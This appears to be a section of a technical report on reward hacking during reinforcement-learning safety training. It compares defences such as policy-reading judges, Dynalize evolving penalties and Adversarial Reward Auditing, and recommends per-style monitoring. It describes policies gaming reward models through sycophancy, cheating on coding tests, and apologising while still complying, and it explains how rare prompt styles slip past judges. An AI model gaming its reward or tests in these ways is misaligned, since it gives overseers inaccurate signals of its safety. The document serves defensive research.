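Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new method and one to either refuse or comply, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly malicious ones, though slightly less safe on those about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale.

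GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. Both comparisons used prompts from real users, so the phrasing is realistic, but the prompts probably include few examples of rare styles. The results are broken down by intent and harm category, not by style.

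### The coverage that policy-reading judges still need

The safety score comes from a reasoning model that reads OpenAI's written policy for the relevant kind of harm. OpenAI used a similar judge in deliberative alignment, which seemed to generalise well to disguised requests. Such a judge needs far fewer preference pairs than an ordinary reward model, because the policy specifies what to look for.

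Clear rules can't compensate for a judge that doesn't understand the response. Suppose a judge misses half the harm in a Swahili robbery poem and gives it 0.7 for safety. If the poem scores 1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.7, which beats the 0.6 for a good refusal. Mu and colleagues tested grading models of four sizes on the same kinds of simple statement, and accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an AI judge passes on its blind spots and linguistic biases to the reward.

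Developers need labelled responses in each style to check the judge, even if they don't train the judge on them. In a table of 500 cells, the 518 responses that Mu and colleagues labelled would average about one per cell. The written policy must also cover the kind of harm in question. The prompts used for policy optimisation must include the style, or the judge will never score responses to prompts written in it.

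### Penalties written during training

Another approach is to correct the reward as new faults appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize, published in October 2026:

reward = reward model score − λ × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 responses, two to each of 16 prompts, and sees which ones the reward model scored above the average for their prompt. If it finds an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to encourage, it can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new response against the list and deducts 0.5 points for each match. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

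Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing, but not on harmful requests. Without penalties, the reward model's score rose throughout training while quality on an outside test peaked and then fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

| Task | Reward | Best test score | Score at end of training |
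|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Early stopping could have preserved the best score in each run, but the penalties also raised that score. Retraining the reward model was less successful. The researchers supplemented the original 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 aimed at the habits they had found in counselling. Accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained on the new reward model exploited it in mostly different ways. Repairing known faults in a safety reward model may similarly leave it open to new exploits.

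Dynalize can respond only to habits that appear in the sampled responses, which makes it a poor safeguard for rare styles. A habit must appear in responses to at least two of the 16 sampled prompts before it can become a penalty. If a style makes up 1% of prompts, a random sample includes two or more of them only about 1% of the time. Over 200 training steps, or about 40 samples, there is a 64% chance that no sample includes two. A developer could instead give the language model a separate sample from each style with little data. If the model can recognise the harm, it might then detect, for example, that responses in one style apologise and then comply.

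### Auditing the reward model's internal activity

Adversarial Reward Auditing, which Beigi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, searches for faults before the main training begins. One language model, the Hacker, learns to write responses that score highly without looking suspicious to a second model, the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability, A, that a response is genuinely good. In the main training, the policy receives

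reward = reward model score × A^γ

where γ controls how strongly suspicion reduces the reward. In a test on high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a response with each pair of averages would earn 0.72 and 0.04. The formula assumes positive scores, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it. A developer using Bradley–Terry scores would need to rescale them first.

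Beigi and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same tasks. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on coding tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
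| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Auditing kept most of the benefit of reinforcement learning and reduced both faults more than the other methods did. It also beat retraining on the same Hacker's responses, so the improvement came from more than the extra data.

None of the tasks involved harmful requests, and the Auditor did not always recognise unfamiliar kinds of exploitation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an Auditor trained to detect either sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75–0.77 at detecting the other. Cross-task scores were only 0.55–0.62 when training or testing involved coding. A developer would probably need to give the Hacker prompts in each style that has little preference data. Even then, the method may miss failures caused by deficient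 preference data, as Beigi and colleagues warn. If the reward model had no pair from which to learn how to judge a film script, its internal activity may not contain the distinction the Auditor needs.

### Choosing prompts for policy optimisation

Training on more prompts gives a policy more chances to exploit the reward. When Shen and colleagues added five million prompts to their original one million, performance did not improve. Their reward model compared each response with a reference, usually a known solution or the best of several earlier answers, so a score above 0.5 should have meant that the response was better than the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the references, and that the highest-scoring ones showed the worst reward hacking.

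With a model of about 150 billion parameters, keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, raised the overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1. In tests on a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

They didn't test the method on safety, where it could backfire. Suppose a reward model scores harmful responses above refusals when prompts are written in a certain style, and the policy still refuses most of those prompts. The refusals will receive low scores, so the method will select the prompts on which training would do the most damage.

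For harmful requests, selecting prompts by the reward model's results on the paired style test would be safer. If the reward gap is often negative in a style, a developer could leave that style out until judges have compared more responses in it. Until then, the policy's behaviour in that style would depend on what it learned from other styles.

### Monitoring each style during training

Average KL divergence can hide a failure in a rare style, just as average compliance can. In the earlier example, the 1% of harmful prompts in the rare style have a reward gap of −0.5, and the rest have a gap of +2. When β = 0.1, the divergence at the optimum is 1.11 in the rare style, but the average is 0.364, close to the 0.357 it would be if the rare style behaved like the rest.

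A developer should set aside a fixed group of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes in each style, and have the policy answer them at regular checkpoints. For each style, the developer should log the average score, the refusal rate on both groups, the share of responses that a judge considers harmful, and the KL divergence. With 200 harmful prompts per style, a harm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a small rise at one checkpoint may be chance.

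The judge that measures harm should be a different model from the one that supplies the reward, preferably trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model not trained on those data. The language model detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. People should also read some responses in each style, since two AI judges can miss the same problems.

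| Change in one style | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Score and judged harm rise, refusals fall | The reward model prefers harm | Stop |
| Score, judged harm and refusals all rise | Responses contain refusal wording but still comply | Stop |
| Score and refusals of harmless lookalikes rise | The reward model favours refusal in general | Stop and add pairs with good answers |
| Score and KL rise, judged harm stays level | Real improvement, or a habit the judge misses | Have people read the responses |
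| Score rises, judged harm falls, lookalikes still receive answers | The training is working | Continue |

The developer should stop a run if the score and judged harm rise together in any prompt style, even if average harm is falling. If this happens at two checkpoints in a row, or if people confirm it at the first, the developer should return to the last checkpoint before harm began to rise. Training can continue without that style while judges compare the responses that exposed the fault.
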